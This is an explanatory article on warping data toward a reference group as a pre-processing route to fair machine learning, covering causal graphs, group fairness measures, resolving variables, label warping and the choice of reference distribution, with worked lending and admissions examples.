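# Warping Data Toward a Reference Group as a Route to Fair Machine Learning

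## What warping is and the terms it rests on

Warping is a way of preparing data so that a machine learning model does not pass on a disadvantage tied to a characteristic such as gender or race. For example, a lender may want to predict who will repay a loan. If women in its past data have smaller savings and a worse recorded credit risk than men, an ordinary model trained on those records will rate women lower. Warping changes the records before training. If a woman's savings exceed those of 70% of women, warping replaces them with the amount that exceeds the savings of 70% of men. It changes her loan amount and recorded risk in the same way and leaves the men's records as they are. The lender then trains an ordinary model on the changed data, without adding a fairness rule.

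In this example, gender is the protected attribute, a characteristic that should not put a person at a disadvantage in the decision. Credit risk is the target, the quantity the model learns to predict, and its recorded value for one person is that person's label. Men are the reference group, so warping moves the women's values to the men's distribution. The warped data are an estimate of data from a fair world, an imagined world in which gender has no unwanted causal effect on credit risk. The example follows the version of the method that Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) developed in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*. They compare it with fairadapt, an earlier method by Plečko and Meinshausen (2020) that also uses people's positions within their group.

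### Where fairness can enter

A developer can try to make a model fairer at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data, and warping is one form of it. In-processing adds an in-training constraint, which is a fairness condition or penalty built into the fitting of the model. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its predictions, for instance by approving applicants in one group at a score of 0.55 or higher and those in the other at 0.60 or higher.

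None of these is best for every purpose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, expect in-processing to give the most useful predictions, because the training optimisation then takes the fairness criterion into account. But the developer needs access to the raw data and the training pipeline, and the technique usually fits only certain kinds of model. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that in-processing can require a lot of computation. Post-processing works on any model, even one whose internals can't be inspected, but a common objection is that it openly sets different thresholds for different groups.

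Pre-processing doesn't restrict the choice of model. If the transformed features are statistically independent of the protected attribute, so are the predictions of any deterministic training process that uses them, though this guarantee depends on how well the transformation achieves that independence. Pre-processing is also popular in practice. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of GitHub projects, found pre-processing in 37.9% of them and post-processing in 17.2%.

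Some pre-processing, however, leaves the data's values unchanged. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) classes as pre-processing both methods that modify the data and methods, such as reweighting, that modify only how much each row counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, work through the arithmetic of reweighting for ten job applicants, five men and five women, of whom four men and two women succeeded. If sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the rows. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. By the same rule, each unsuccessful woman gets 0.67, each successful man 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. These weights make the success rate 60% for each sex without changing any entry in the table.

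*Fair WASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) introduces FairWASP, which looks for weights that equalise the groups' outcome rates to within a tolerance while keeping the reweighted data as close as possible to the original distribution. Whole-number weights are optimal, so the method amounts to duplicating some rows and deleting others. Xiong and colleagues were partly motivated by a concern that altering the attributes or labels of customers and patients may be unethical or even illegal in finance and healthcare. That objection applies directly to warping. However, reweighting cannot increase a particular woman's savings, and a model trained on the reweighted rows still scores new women on their savings as recorded.

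### Three group measures and their conflict

Most work on fair machine learning judges a model by comparing statistics between groups. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) illustrates the main ones with 100 invented loan applicants, 60 in an orange group and 40 in a blue group.

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model predicts repayment (true positive) | 28 | 8 |
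| Would repay, model predicts default (false negative) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, model predicts repayment (false positive) | 8 | 4 |
| Would default, model predicts default (true negative) | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Demographic parity means equal rates of positive predictions across groups or, for a model that gives scores, equal average scores. The model predicts repayment for 36 of the 60 orange applicants (60%) and 12 of the 40 blue ones (30%), so it violates demographic parity.

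Equalized odds requires both groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and the model meets neither condition. Among applicants who would default, it wrongly predicts repayment for 8 of 20 in the orange group (40%) and 4 of 20 in the blue group (20%). (The paper's running text swaps these two percentages.) Among those who would repay, it wrongly predicts default for 12 of 40 orange applicants (30%) and 12 of 20 blue ones (60%).

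Predictive parity means that positive predictions are correct equally often in each group. Here 28 of 36 are correct for the orange group (78%) and 8 of 12 for the blue group (67%), so predictive parity also fails.

A better model would not remove every disparity, because the groups differ in their base rates, the shares of people who would in fact repay. The base rate is 67% in the orange group (40 of 60) and 50% in the blue group (20 of 40). Suppose the developer gives the blue group the orange group's error rates. The model then predicts repayment for 14 of the 20 blue applicants who would repay and for 8 of the 20 who would default. Equalized odds now holds, but only 64% of the blue group's positive predictions are correct (14 of 22), against 78% of the orange group's. The model also predicts repayment for 55% of blue applicants, against 60% of orange applicants.

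Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity into one line:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The factor p/(1 − p) is 2 for the orange group and 1 for the blue group. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the orange group's FPR has to be twice the blue group's.

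The formula also explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica objected to the tool's unequal error rates, and the tool's maker replied that it satisfied predictive parity. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

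Demographic parity can also conflict with the other criteria. When equalized odds holds, the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the adjusted example, this is (0.67 − 0.50) × (0.70 − 0.40), or the five points found above. If base rates differ, the gap closes only when the model approves future defaulters as readily as people who would repay, which makes the model useless. Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together, but Garg and colleagues show that the true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. To match a 70% true positive rate in the orange group, the model would have to recognise about 93% of the blue applicants who would repay.

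The two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, for scores rather than yes-or-no predictions, these are the only cases in which all of its fairness conditions can hold. The conditions are that a score of, say, 0.7 means a 70% chance in either group, and that the groups have the same average score among people who turn out positive and the same average score among those who turn out negative. Even perfect prediction violates demographic parity when base rates differ, since a flawless model would approve 67% of the orange group and 50% of the blue. With equal base rates, all three group measures can hold. For yes-or-no predictions, equalized odds then guarantees demographic parity and, as long as the model predicts that someone will repay, predictive parity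 too.

Warping brings the base rates together in the data the model learns from, because it moves women's labels as well as their features to the men's distribution. But the repayments the lender later observes come from the actual world, where the rates may still differ. Bothmann and colleagues report the group measures only as description, not as tests of fairness, because in their view none of these measures reflects a clearly defined concept of fairness.

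### Ranks and quantiles

A person's rank is the share of their group whose value is no higher than theirs. A quantile converts a share back to a value. For example, the 0.40 quantile of loan amounts is the amount that 40% of the group do not exceed. Warping takes a person's rank in their own group and replaces their value with the quantile at that rank in the reference group. Suppose a woman applies for 2,000, and 40% of women her age apply for that much or less, so her rank is 0.40. If the 0.40 quantile among men of the same age is 2,600, her warped amount is 2,600.

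The method compares people of the same age because age also affects loan amounts, and the method is meant to remove only the influence of gender. Warping changes the women's loan amounts but keeps their order within each age, so a woman who applied for more than another woman of the same age still does after warping.

The step assumes that a woman at a given position among women would hold the same position among everyone in the fair world. Nobody can check this for an individual woman, because nobody observes her in both worlds. For this reason, Bothmann and colleagues call the approach "quasi-individual".

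In their results on the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan records, warping raised one 22-year-old woman's loan amount from 1,567 to 2,095 and changed her savings entry from small to not small. A model trained on the recorded data gave her a 58% chance of being a good risk, and a model trained on the warped data gave her 79%. Because savings has only two values in these data, nearly everyone is tied with many others, so the method uses predicted probabilities for such variables.

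### Reading a causal graph

Ranks determine how far a value moves. Which values should move depends on what gender affects, and a causal graph records the assumptions about that. It is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The credit example has five variables:

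| Variable | Values | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (protected attribute) | female, male | none |
| Age | years | none |
| Amount of credit applied for | number | gender, age |
| Savings | 1 = small, 0 = not small | gender, age |
| Risk (target) | 1 = good, 0 = bad | gender, age, amount, savings |

Each variable also depends on its own chance influences, which the graph leaves out. Without them, gender and age would determine a person's savings exactly.

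Gender affects risk along each path of arrows that leads from gender to risk. The single arrow from gender to risk is the direct effect, which covers any difference in recorded risk between a woman and a man with the same age, amount and savings. Two indirect paths pass through amount and savings, which are mediators, or features through which the protected attribute affects the target. Age also affects risk, but no arrow leads from gender to age, so warping does not change age.

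Leaving an arrow out of the graph is also an assumption. If women in the data were younger than men because of their gender, the graph would be wrong and warping would leave part of the gender effect in place. Bothmann and colleagues chose this graph for illustration and claim no empirical support for it.

### Why deleting the gender column is not enough

Deleting gender from the data and training on the rest would be the simplest remedy, but it leaves the path in the graph from gender through savings to risk. Suppose that 60% of women and 20% of men have small savings, and that 60% of people with small savings are good risks, compared with 80% of everyone else. A model trained only on savings will give women an average score of 0.68 and men 0.76, so the whole gap remains.

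The labels add to the problem. If women have worse risk ratings in past records than men with equal savings, a model without the gender column can still reproduce some of that difference, because small savings partly indicate that the applicant is a woman. In the German Credit data, warping also changed savings more than any other feature, with a normalised shift of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the loan amount.

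The problem usually grows with the number of features. Barocas and colleagues note that many features, each only slightly correlated with gender, can together predict it accurately, as a browsing history does. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise rejects deleting the sensitive feature as naive, because other features act as proxies for it.

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the protected column by training decision trees with and without it. On US census data, the gap between men and women in predicted high income was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, where the model predicted a prestigious occupation, the gap fell from 34.91 to 17.92 points. Deletion can help, but how much depends on how well the remaining columns predict the protected one.

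A lender could go further and delete savings as well. When Kamiran and Calders removed the columns most correlated with the protected attribute, the gap shrank further, but accuracy also fell. Savings helps predict repayment for both women and men. Warping keeps the column, and a woman who has saved more than other women her age keeps that advantage.

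## Deciding which effects of the protected attribute to remove

Before warping the data, a developer has to decide which differences between women and men should not count. They cannot decide this from data alone, because the answer depends on what fair treatment is. The warping method builds on an answer in *What is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2025; first version released in 2022).

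### Treating equals equally

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl start from Aristotle's idea that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. This idea doesn't specify who counts as equal, which depends on the task. Two people with the same income are equals for income tax, but they may not be equals for a lender if one has large debts.

A person's task-specific merit is whatever matters for the task at hand. In lending, it could be the probability of repaying. A treatment t is fair if t = s(m), where m is the person's merit and s is a rule that society or the decision-maker has adopted. If the rule is to approve applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying and reject the rest, two applicants with an 80% chance must both get the loan, and an applicant with a 50% chance must not.

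A lender can't observe these probabilities, so it estimates them with a model, and the estimates may be wrong. Suppose the model gives a man 60% when his chance is really 80%, and the lender rejects him while approving others whose chance is also 80%. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl call this descriptively unfair. It can happen to anyone, even when no protected attribute is involved. Only accurate predictions for individuals prevent it, so the three researchers treat predictive performance as a condition of fairness.

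In the view of Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, an accurate model can still be unfair. Suppose a woman's chance of repaying a loan is 60%, but would be 80% if gender had no influence on her savings or anything else that bears on repayment. The model correctly gives her 60%, and the lender rejects her. They call this normatively unfair because they count people as equal if their merit would be equal in a fair world, where the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the target. In that world, she is the equal of a man with an 80% chance.

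*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to income. If a society decides that an individual woman is not responsible for the gender pay gap, a lender should correct her income for the gap before deciding on her loan application.

Most people would agree that a lender should not reject a woman for being a woman. To conclude that the lender should also disregard her smaller savings, which do affect repayment, the argument needs the further premise that a difference caused by gender is no more relevant than gender itself. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) support this premise by pointing to social norms and anti-discrimination laws, which forbid distinguishing between people by protected attributes. But people could accept those laws and still reasonably dispute the premise, because they may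 think the laws cover only some of the ways gender affects repayment.

### The credit graph in the two worlds

For the credit example, the argument translates into two causal graphs. The table lists where the arrows from each variable lead.

| Arrows from | In the actual world, lead to | In the fair world, lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | amount, savings, risk | nothing |
| Age | amount, savings, risk | amount, savings, risk |
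| Amount | risk | risk |
| Savings | risk | risk |

The fair world's graph omits three of the eight arrows, those from gender to amount, savings and risk. Gender stays in the graph, so the fair world still contains women and men, but knowing someone's gender no longer helps predict anything else about them.

Deleting the arrow from gender to savings cuts the path from gender through savings to risk, and removes only the part of savings that gender accounts for. The arrow from savings to risk stays. Deleting it would also cut the path, but savings would then no longer help to predict repayment for anyone.

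Age also keeps all its arrows because gender is the only protected attribute in this example. A lender who regarded age as protected would have to delete the arrows from age as well.

### Removing every path or keeping some

Bothmann and colleagues remove every path from gender to risk. The main alternative is to keep the paths that run through a resolving variable, a mediator whose dependence on the protected attribute is acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues introduced the term in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) and illustrated it with graduate admissions at Berkeley.

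Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed those admissions in 1975. The university as a whole admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. When the researchers adjusted for department, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate.

The treatment of department choice can determine whether warping removes a gap in admission rates. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to two departments. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, and neither favours men or women. If 80 of the men and 20 of the women apply to the easier department, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. If department choice is a resolving variable, warping leaves it unchanged and the gap of 24 percentage points remains. If it isn't, warping changes the women's choices to match the men's distribution, and the women's admission rate rises to 52%.

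Plečko and Meinshausen, who introduced fairadapt in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, suggest leaving department choice unwarped if one can argue that everybody is free to make it. But as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out, Bickel and colleagues concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward fields that were more crowded and less well funded. On that view, the outcome can be unfair even if every admissions committee was impartial.

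Both positions are compatible with the same admissions data, and they may answer different questions. An auditor asking whether the committees discriminated has good reason to treat department choice as a resolving variable, but a university that wants to offer places as it would in a world without gendered schooling does not.

Even the auditor must assume that nothing unmeasured affects both department choice and admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that most fairness papers discussing the case make this assumption. Suppose instead that only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to a department dominated by men. Equal admission rates in that department would then hide a bias against them, because better-prepared applicants should have been admitted at a higher rate.

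Kilbertus and colleagues turn the idea into a general criterion. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If there are no resolving variables, the criterion forbids every path from the attribute to the prediction and becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, it becomes a causal counterpart of equalized odds. Part of the conflict between the group measures is therefore a disagreement about which variables count as resolving.

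Under this criterion, every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint. They contrast it with a benevolent viewpoint, under which every path is acceptable except those through a proxy that the developer considers illegitimate, such as a person's name. Under the benevolent viewpoint, the path through savings would be acceptable unless someone objected to it.

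Statistics can't replace these judgements. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can detect unresolved discrimination in general, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables. Two causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution, and a path that avoids the resolving variable may exist in only one of them. The developer therefore has to supply the graph, and any error in it carries over into the warped values.

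The same variable can be resolving in one application and not in another. Plečko and Meinshausen give the example of physical strength. When recruiting students for an athletics training programme, one may not want to give men an advantage for being stronger, so strength is not resolving. It may be resolving when hiring for a physical job. Suppose a job involves lifting 40 kg crates, and a woman who can lift 32 kg has the same rank among women as a man who can lift 45 kg has among men. Warping would raise her recorded strength to 45 kg, but she still couldn't lift the crates.

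Ignoring this distinction also affects other applicants. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that methods which remove the whole gender difference may reject a man in favour of a much weaker woman and severely reduce accuracy. Military fitness standards follow a similar distinction. According to *A Critical Review of the Baseline Soldier Physical Readiness Requirements Study* (2021), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, consider it reasonable for general fitness standards to differ between women and men, since the purpose of general standards is to promote health. But they want the standards for a specific occupation to be the same for everyone who performs its tasks.

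Bothmann and colleagues give a legal argument for removing the protected attribute's effects along every path. They believe this fits the many laws that prohibit discrimination based on a protected attribute, whatever path the effect takes, and they cite the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union.

American employment law fits this less well. *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII*, a law review article on the employment title of the Civil Rights Act, distinguishes strength tests with a single pass mark from those with separate pass marks for women and men. If a single pass mark excludes more women than men, the employer has to show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The article argues that setting separate pass marks is itself sex discrimination, which only a genuine occupational requirement can justify, but acknowledges that the court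 in *Bauer* took the opposite view.

Warping an applicant's strength would work much like setting separate pass marks for men and women, because it judges each woman by her position among women. According to the article, an employer who removed the effect of sex that passes through strength could be breaking the law they were trying to follow.

The strict rule is only a default. Leininger and colleagues mention that *What is Fairness?* also defines a version of the fair world that keeps the effects people judge admissible. If a lender decided that savings reflect free choices, it could treat savings as a resolving variable. It would then keep the arrow from gender to savings and remove the arrows from gender to amount and to risk. Women with small savings would still get lower scores because of those savings.

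Keeping a path weakens the fairness guarantee. Plečko and Meinshausen show that their method guarantees demographic parity when there are no resolving variables. With resolving variables, it guarantees only that gender makes no difference once those variables are held at the same values. In the credit example, the average scores of women and men could still differ by as much as the difference in their savings explains.

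The case for removing the effect of sex on savings seems stronger than the case for removing its effect on strength in a lifting job. If women save less because employers pay them less, the gap is hard to describe as a free choice. But savings, like strength, affect the outcome being predicted, because borrowers repay from the money they actually have. The same problem arises with the target variable.

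### Three related ideas of fairness

The fair world is easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. A model is counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to the other group. Checking this requires changing more than the entry in the gender column. If a woman had been a man, her savings and loan amount might also have differed, and the prediction has to stay the same after those changes too.

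Counterfactual fairness involves imagining one person in a different group, whereas in the fair world everyone keeps their group and group membership has no effect. A model can also be counterfactually fair without being fair in the sense of Bothmann, Peters and Bischl. If it predicts a 70% chance of repaying for every applicant, changing an applicant's gender would not change the prediction, but the model treats unequals equally.

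Another difference, according to Bothmann and colleagues, is that they do not require the decision about a person to be the same in the actual world and the warped one. They use the difference between the two predictions, such as the 58% and 79% for the 22-year-old woman in the German Credit data, to measure how strongly gender has disadvantaged a person.

The two ideas nevertheless overlap. Leininger and colleagues find that the fair world satisfies the condition for counterfactual fairness, but they regard it as a key difference that counterfactual fairness does not always produce fairness between groups. This difference disappears in the credit example, where no arrow leads into the protected attribute. Plečko and Meinshausen show that in such cases even a weaker form of counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity.

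Sorelle Friedler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without causal reasoning, using an assumption they call "we're all equal". It holds that groups are essentially the same in their true characteristics, which nobody can observe, and that differences in the recorded features arise in measurement or recording. This implies that the target should be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Leininger and colleagues note that this independence also holds in the fair world.

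The reasons differ, however. "We're all equal" is an assumption about what people are like, and it is false if the groups' true characteristics differ. The argument for the fair world does not depend on this assumption. Even if a bank has measured a woman's small savings perfectly, society may still decide not to hold them against her.

Leininger and colleagues blur this distinction when they justify equal base rates by presuming that the actual differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. That is a strong empirical claim and is hard to establish for any particular data set. The normative argument is safer because it requires only a decision about which differences should count.

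In a 2021 paper on European non-discrimination law, Sandra Wachter and colleagues divide fairness methods by how they treat existing inequality. Bias-preserving methods take the recorded outcomes as given and are designed to spread the model's errors evenly across groups, while bias-transforming methods are designed to change the inequality itself. Wachter and colleagues connect these with the legal ideas of formal and substantive equality, respectively.

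*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* classifies equalized odds and predictive parity as bias-preserving because both compare predictions with real-world labels. For the orange and blue loan applicants, a perfectly accurate model would satisfy both measures and still approve the two groups at different rates. If past discrimination caused the difference in repayment, the model's decisions would reproduce that difference while still satisfying both measures.

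Bothmann and colleagues classify warping as bias-transforming and use it to account for what Wachter and colleagues call "historical inequalities which actively ought to be eroded". Whether a method is bias-transforming depends on the labels as well as the formula. Equalized odds computed on warped labels does not preserve the recorded inequality, because the warped labels no longer contain it.

### When to warp the target

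Bothmann and colleagues warp the target along with the features, as do Plečko and Meinshausen. Whether this makes sense depends on what the target records.

Some labels record a human decision. For example, Leininger and colleagues use mortgage data reported under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which show whether lenders approved or denied applications. Leininger and colleagues also cite repeated findings of race and gender discrimination in US mortgage markets. If loan officers rejected women whom they would have approved as men, a denial is weak evidence of whether the applicant would have repaid. Warping the label then estimates what the officers would have decided without the bias. This doesn't contradict any fact about repayment, because the label records only the officers' decision.

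Other labels record events. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men take out loans, and that 300 of the women and 200 of the men default. These defaults happened, even if their causes were unjust. Warping the labels lowers the women's default rate from 30% to 20%, and a model trained on the warped labels will predict an average of 20% for women. That may be the right rate for the fair world, but if the lender gives loans to 1,000 similar women in the actual world, it should still expect about 300 defaults, not the 200 that the model predicts.

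Bothmann, Peters and Bischl don't consider this a mistake, because the prediction is meant to establish what treatment a person deserves. But someone has to bear the cost of the extra 100 defaults, whether the lender, other borrowers through higher interest, or the state through a guarantee. The women who default bear some of it too, since they owe money they could not repay from their actual savings. A lender that warps event labels therefore also needs an ordinary forecast trained on the recorded labels, at least to know how much money to set aside.

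A developer could also warp the features and leave the event labels unchanged. Plečko and Meinshausen's argument for equal predictions relies only on the transformed features, so it holds for any classifier trained on them. In the example, a model without the gender column would predict an average default rate of about 25% for both groups. It would predict the correct total of 500 defaults, but understate the women's risk by five percentage points and overstate the men's by five. With warped labels, it would predict a 20% rate for both groups and a total of 400 defaults. Leaving the labels unchanged therefore keeps the lender's overall forecast accurate, but gives both groups worse average scores than they would have in a fair world modelled on men.

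Many labels depend on both an event and people's decisions. Records of reoffending, such as those in the COMPAS data, include only the offences the authorities learned of. If police stop black people more often, they will detect more of their offences. Warping such labels would correct for unequal policing, but it would also remove any difference in actual offending, and the labels alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

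### The objection to intervening on race or gender

All of this reasoning treats gender or race as a cause. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to this in 2019, in a critique of how researchers define racial discrimination. A common definition asks whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains the objection that this question reduces race to skin colour. Race is a social category, and belonging to one partly means having a certain history of schooling, housing and treatment by others. Someone who differs only in skin colour therefore does not represent what it would be to belong to another race.

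The same problem arises for gender and savings. If lower pay and interrupted careers are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, they are not simply effects of gender. It is then unclear what it would mean to change a woman's gender and observe the effect on her savings.

Kilbertus and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They consider interventions on race or gender notoriously difficult to conceive of, especially for individuals, and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial, so they propose intervening on proxies instead, such as names or the languages people speak at home. An employer can change the name on an application, but this addresses only how people react to the name. It would not help a lender decide what to do about savings.

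Bothmann and colleagues reply that their method never intervenes on gender. It changes only each woman's loan amount, savings and risk, and she remains a woman in the data. By contrast, fairadapt sets gender to its baseline value. Plečko and Meinshausen describe the result as an answer to the question "What would my attributes look like, had I been male?", which is the kind of question Kohler-Hausmann rejects.

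The reply changes what the warped values mean more than how they are computed. As Plečko and Meinshausen note, if no arrow leads into gender in the causal graph, setting gender to male gives the same distribution as looking only at the men in the data. Both methods therefore take their replacement values from the data recorded for men. Bothmann and colleagues can describe these values as a fairer basis for a decision without claiming that they show what a particular woman would have been like as a man.

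The objection also applies to the causal graph itself. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), Kohler-Hausmann questions the attribute nodes and one-way arrows of causal graphs altogether. The essay concludes that sorting paths into fair and unfair ones only partly answers this. Bothmann and colleagues' graph also has a gender node with an arrow to savings. If having small savings is part of what makes up women's social position, that arrow misdescribes the relationship, whether or not anyone intervenes on gender.

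A lender could give up the causal reading and still argue that the difference in savings between women and men should not count. It would then need another reason for leaving age unwarped and for comparing women with men of the same age, since the method bases both choices on the arrows in the graph.

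## Choosing the distribution to warp toward

In the credit example, men are the reference group, so only the women's values move. A lender could instead move the men's values to the women's distribution, or move both groups to a distribution between the two. All three choices close the gap between the groups, but each leaves scores at a different overall level.

### One gap, three levels

Suppose four women and four men apply for loans. The table ranks the applicants within each group by their chance of repaying, and gives the value halfway between each woman's chance and that of the man with the same rank. To keep the arithmetic short, the example warps these chances directly instead of the features and labels behind them.

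| Position in own group | Women | Men | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| Highest | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Approved at 0.70 or higher | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Without warping, the lender approves one woman and three men. If it warps the women's data to the men's distribution, it approves three of each. If it warps the men's data to the women's distribution, it approves one of each, and if it warps both to the halfway distribution, it approves two of each. All three choices give women and men the same number of approvals, but the lender makes six loans in the first case, two in the second and four in the third.

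The choice of reference matters here because the lender uses a fixed threshold of 0.70, perhaps having worked out that loans below it lose money. If the lender instead had money for exactly four loans and gave them to the highest-scoring applicants, all three references would select the same people, the two highest-ranked women and the two highest-ranked men.

Plečko and Meinshausen call the choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary" and use parole to show its effect. A model trained on data adapted to the white distribution predicts fewer new offences than one trained on data adapted to the black distribution. A parole board with a fixed risk limit would therefore release more people from both groups under the white baseline.

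Bothmann and colleagues consider a male reference, a female reference and something in between "equally valid" for removing the effect of gender. They are right about this, because gender predicts nothing in any of the three resulting worlds. But a lender also has to decide how many loans to make, and removing the effect of gender does not determine that number.

### What happened when the direction was reversed

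Bothmann and colleagues tested both directions of warping in their simulation, where they could compare the warped data with a fair world they had generated. Women made up 31% of the simulated applicants and scored 0.112 lower on average. Warping women's data toward men's reduced this gap to −0.002, and warping men's data toward women's reduced it to 0.007. Applicants' ranks were also nearly the same in both directions, with a correlation of 0.96.

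Warping in reverse did worse on one statistical test, which compared the average change in scores that warping produced in each run with the change needed to match the true fair world. The test found no mismatch in 86% of runs in the normal direction and 64% in reverse. The mismatches it did detect were small, averaging 0.004. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that direction has no relevant effect on performance and attribute the differences to the unequal group sizes. They recommend warping the smaller group toward the larger.

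Their appendix complicates this conclusion. It compares women and men on five measures: accuracy, the share of positive predictions that are correct, the false positive rate, the true positive rate and the rate of positive predictions. For each measure, the women's value is divided by the men's, and a model passes the check if the ratio lies between 0.95 and about 1.05. The table gives the average number of checks passed.

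| Data | Women warped to men | Men warped to women |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Residual-based warping (Bothmann and colleagues) | 4.70 | 2.53 |
| fairadapt (Plečko and Meinshausen) | 4.27 | 4.28 |
| True fair world | 4.60 | 4.64 |

When the direction of warping was reversed, residual-based warping still equalised the rate of positive predictions, with a ratio of 1.00. But the false positive ratio was 1.44, so among people labelled bad risks, the model rated women as good risks 44% more often than men. The accuracy ratio was 0.94, almost the same as in the recorded data.

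The female reference can't be the cause, because the true fair world built on it passed 4.64 checks. The group sizes don't seem to be a sufficient explanation either, since fairadapt used the same sizes and lost nothing on these checks. One possible cause is that residual-based warping produces yes-or-no labels by applying a cut-off to warped scores, whereas fairadapt draws some labels at random. The experiment does not isolate this difference, and Bothmann and colleagues describe the reversed results only as somewhat inconclusive.

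Bothmann and colleagues report these measures only as description, but the ratios can be compared here with those from the true fair world, which data that imitate it well should roughly match. The reversed data did not, so a developer who wants the smaller group as the reference has reason to try fairadapt, or at least to compare error rates before relying on the residual-based method.

The advice to warp the smaller group toward the larger is meant to improve statistical efficiency, but it can also decide lending policy. If 70% of a lender's applicants were women, following it would mean moving the men down to the women's distribution. In the example with eight applicants, that would reduce approvals at the fixed threshold from four to two.

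### Meeting between the groups

The idea of moving both groups goes back at least to Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They wanted to repair a data set so that nobody could tell a person's group from the other columns. To do this, they take a person's rank within their own group, find the value at that rank in every group, and replace the person's value with the median of these, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

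They illustrate this with invented SAT scores, in which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100 and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both have 625 after the repair.

Feldman and colleagues justify the median by showing that it minimises the total earthmover distance, which is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. With only two groups, this criterion does not favour the midpoint. The second-ranked woman and man in the lending example are 0.15 apart. Their combined movement is 0.15 whether she moves the whole way, he does, or they meet somewhere between.

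Squared distance does favour the midpoint, because it penalises one large move more than two small ones. If the woman moves 0.15, the squared distance is 0.0225. If each moves 0.075, it is half that. The distribution that minimises the total squared distance to the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the population, is the Wasserstein barycenter. For a single numerical variable, it is easy to compute by taking the weighted average of the groups' quantiles at every rank:

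Q(u) = p₁Q₁(u) + p₂Q₂(u)

Here u is the rank, Q₁ and Q₂ are the two groups' quantile functions, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares.

The measure of distance affects who has to move. Counted per person, total absolute movement is smallest when the whole smaller group moves to the larger group's distribution, as Bothmann and colleagues also recommend. Total squared movement is smallest when both groups move and the smaller group moves further.

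*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) gives a further reason to choose the barycenter. Suppose a model predicts a number, such as a salary, and its predictions must have the same distribution in both groups. Among models that meet this condition, the one with the smallest mean squared error gives both groups the barycenter of the two distributions that the best unconstrained model would give them.

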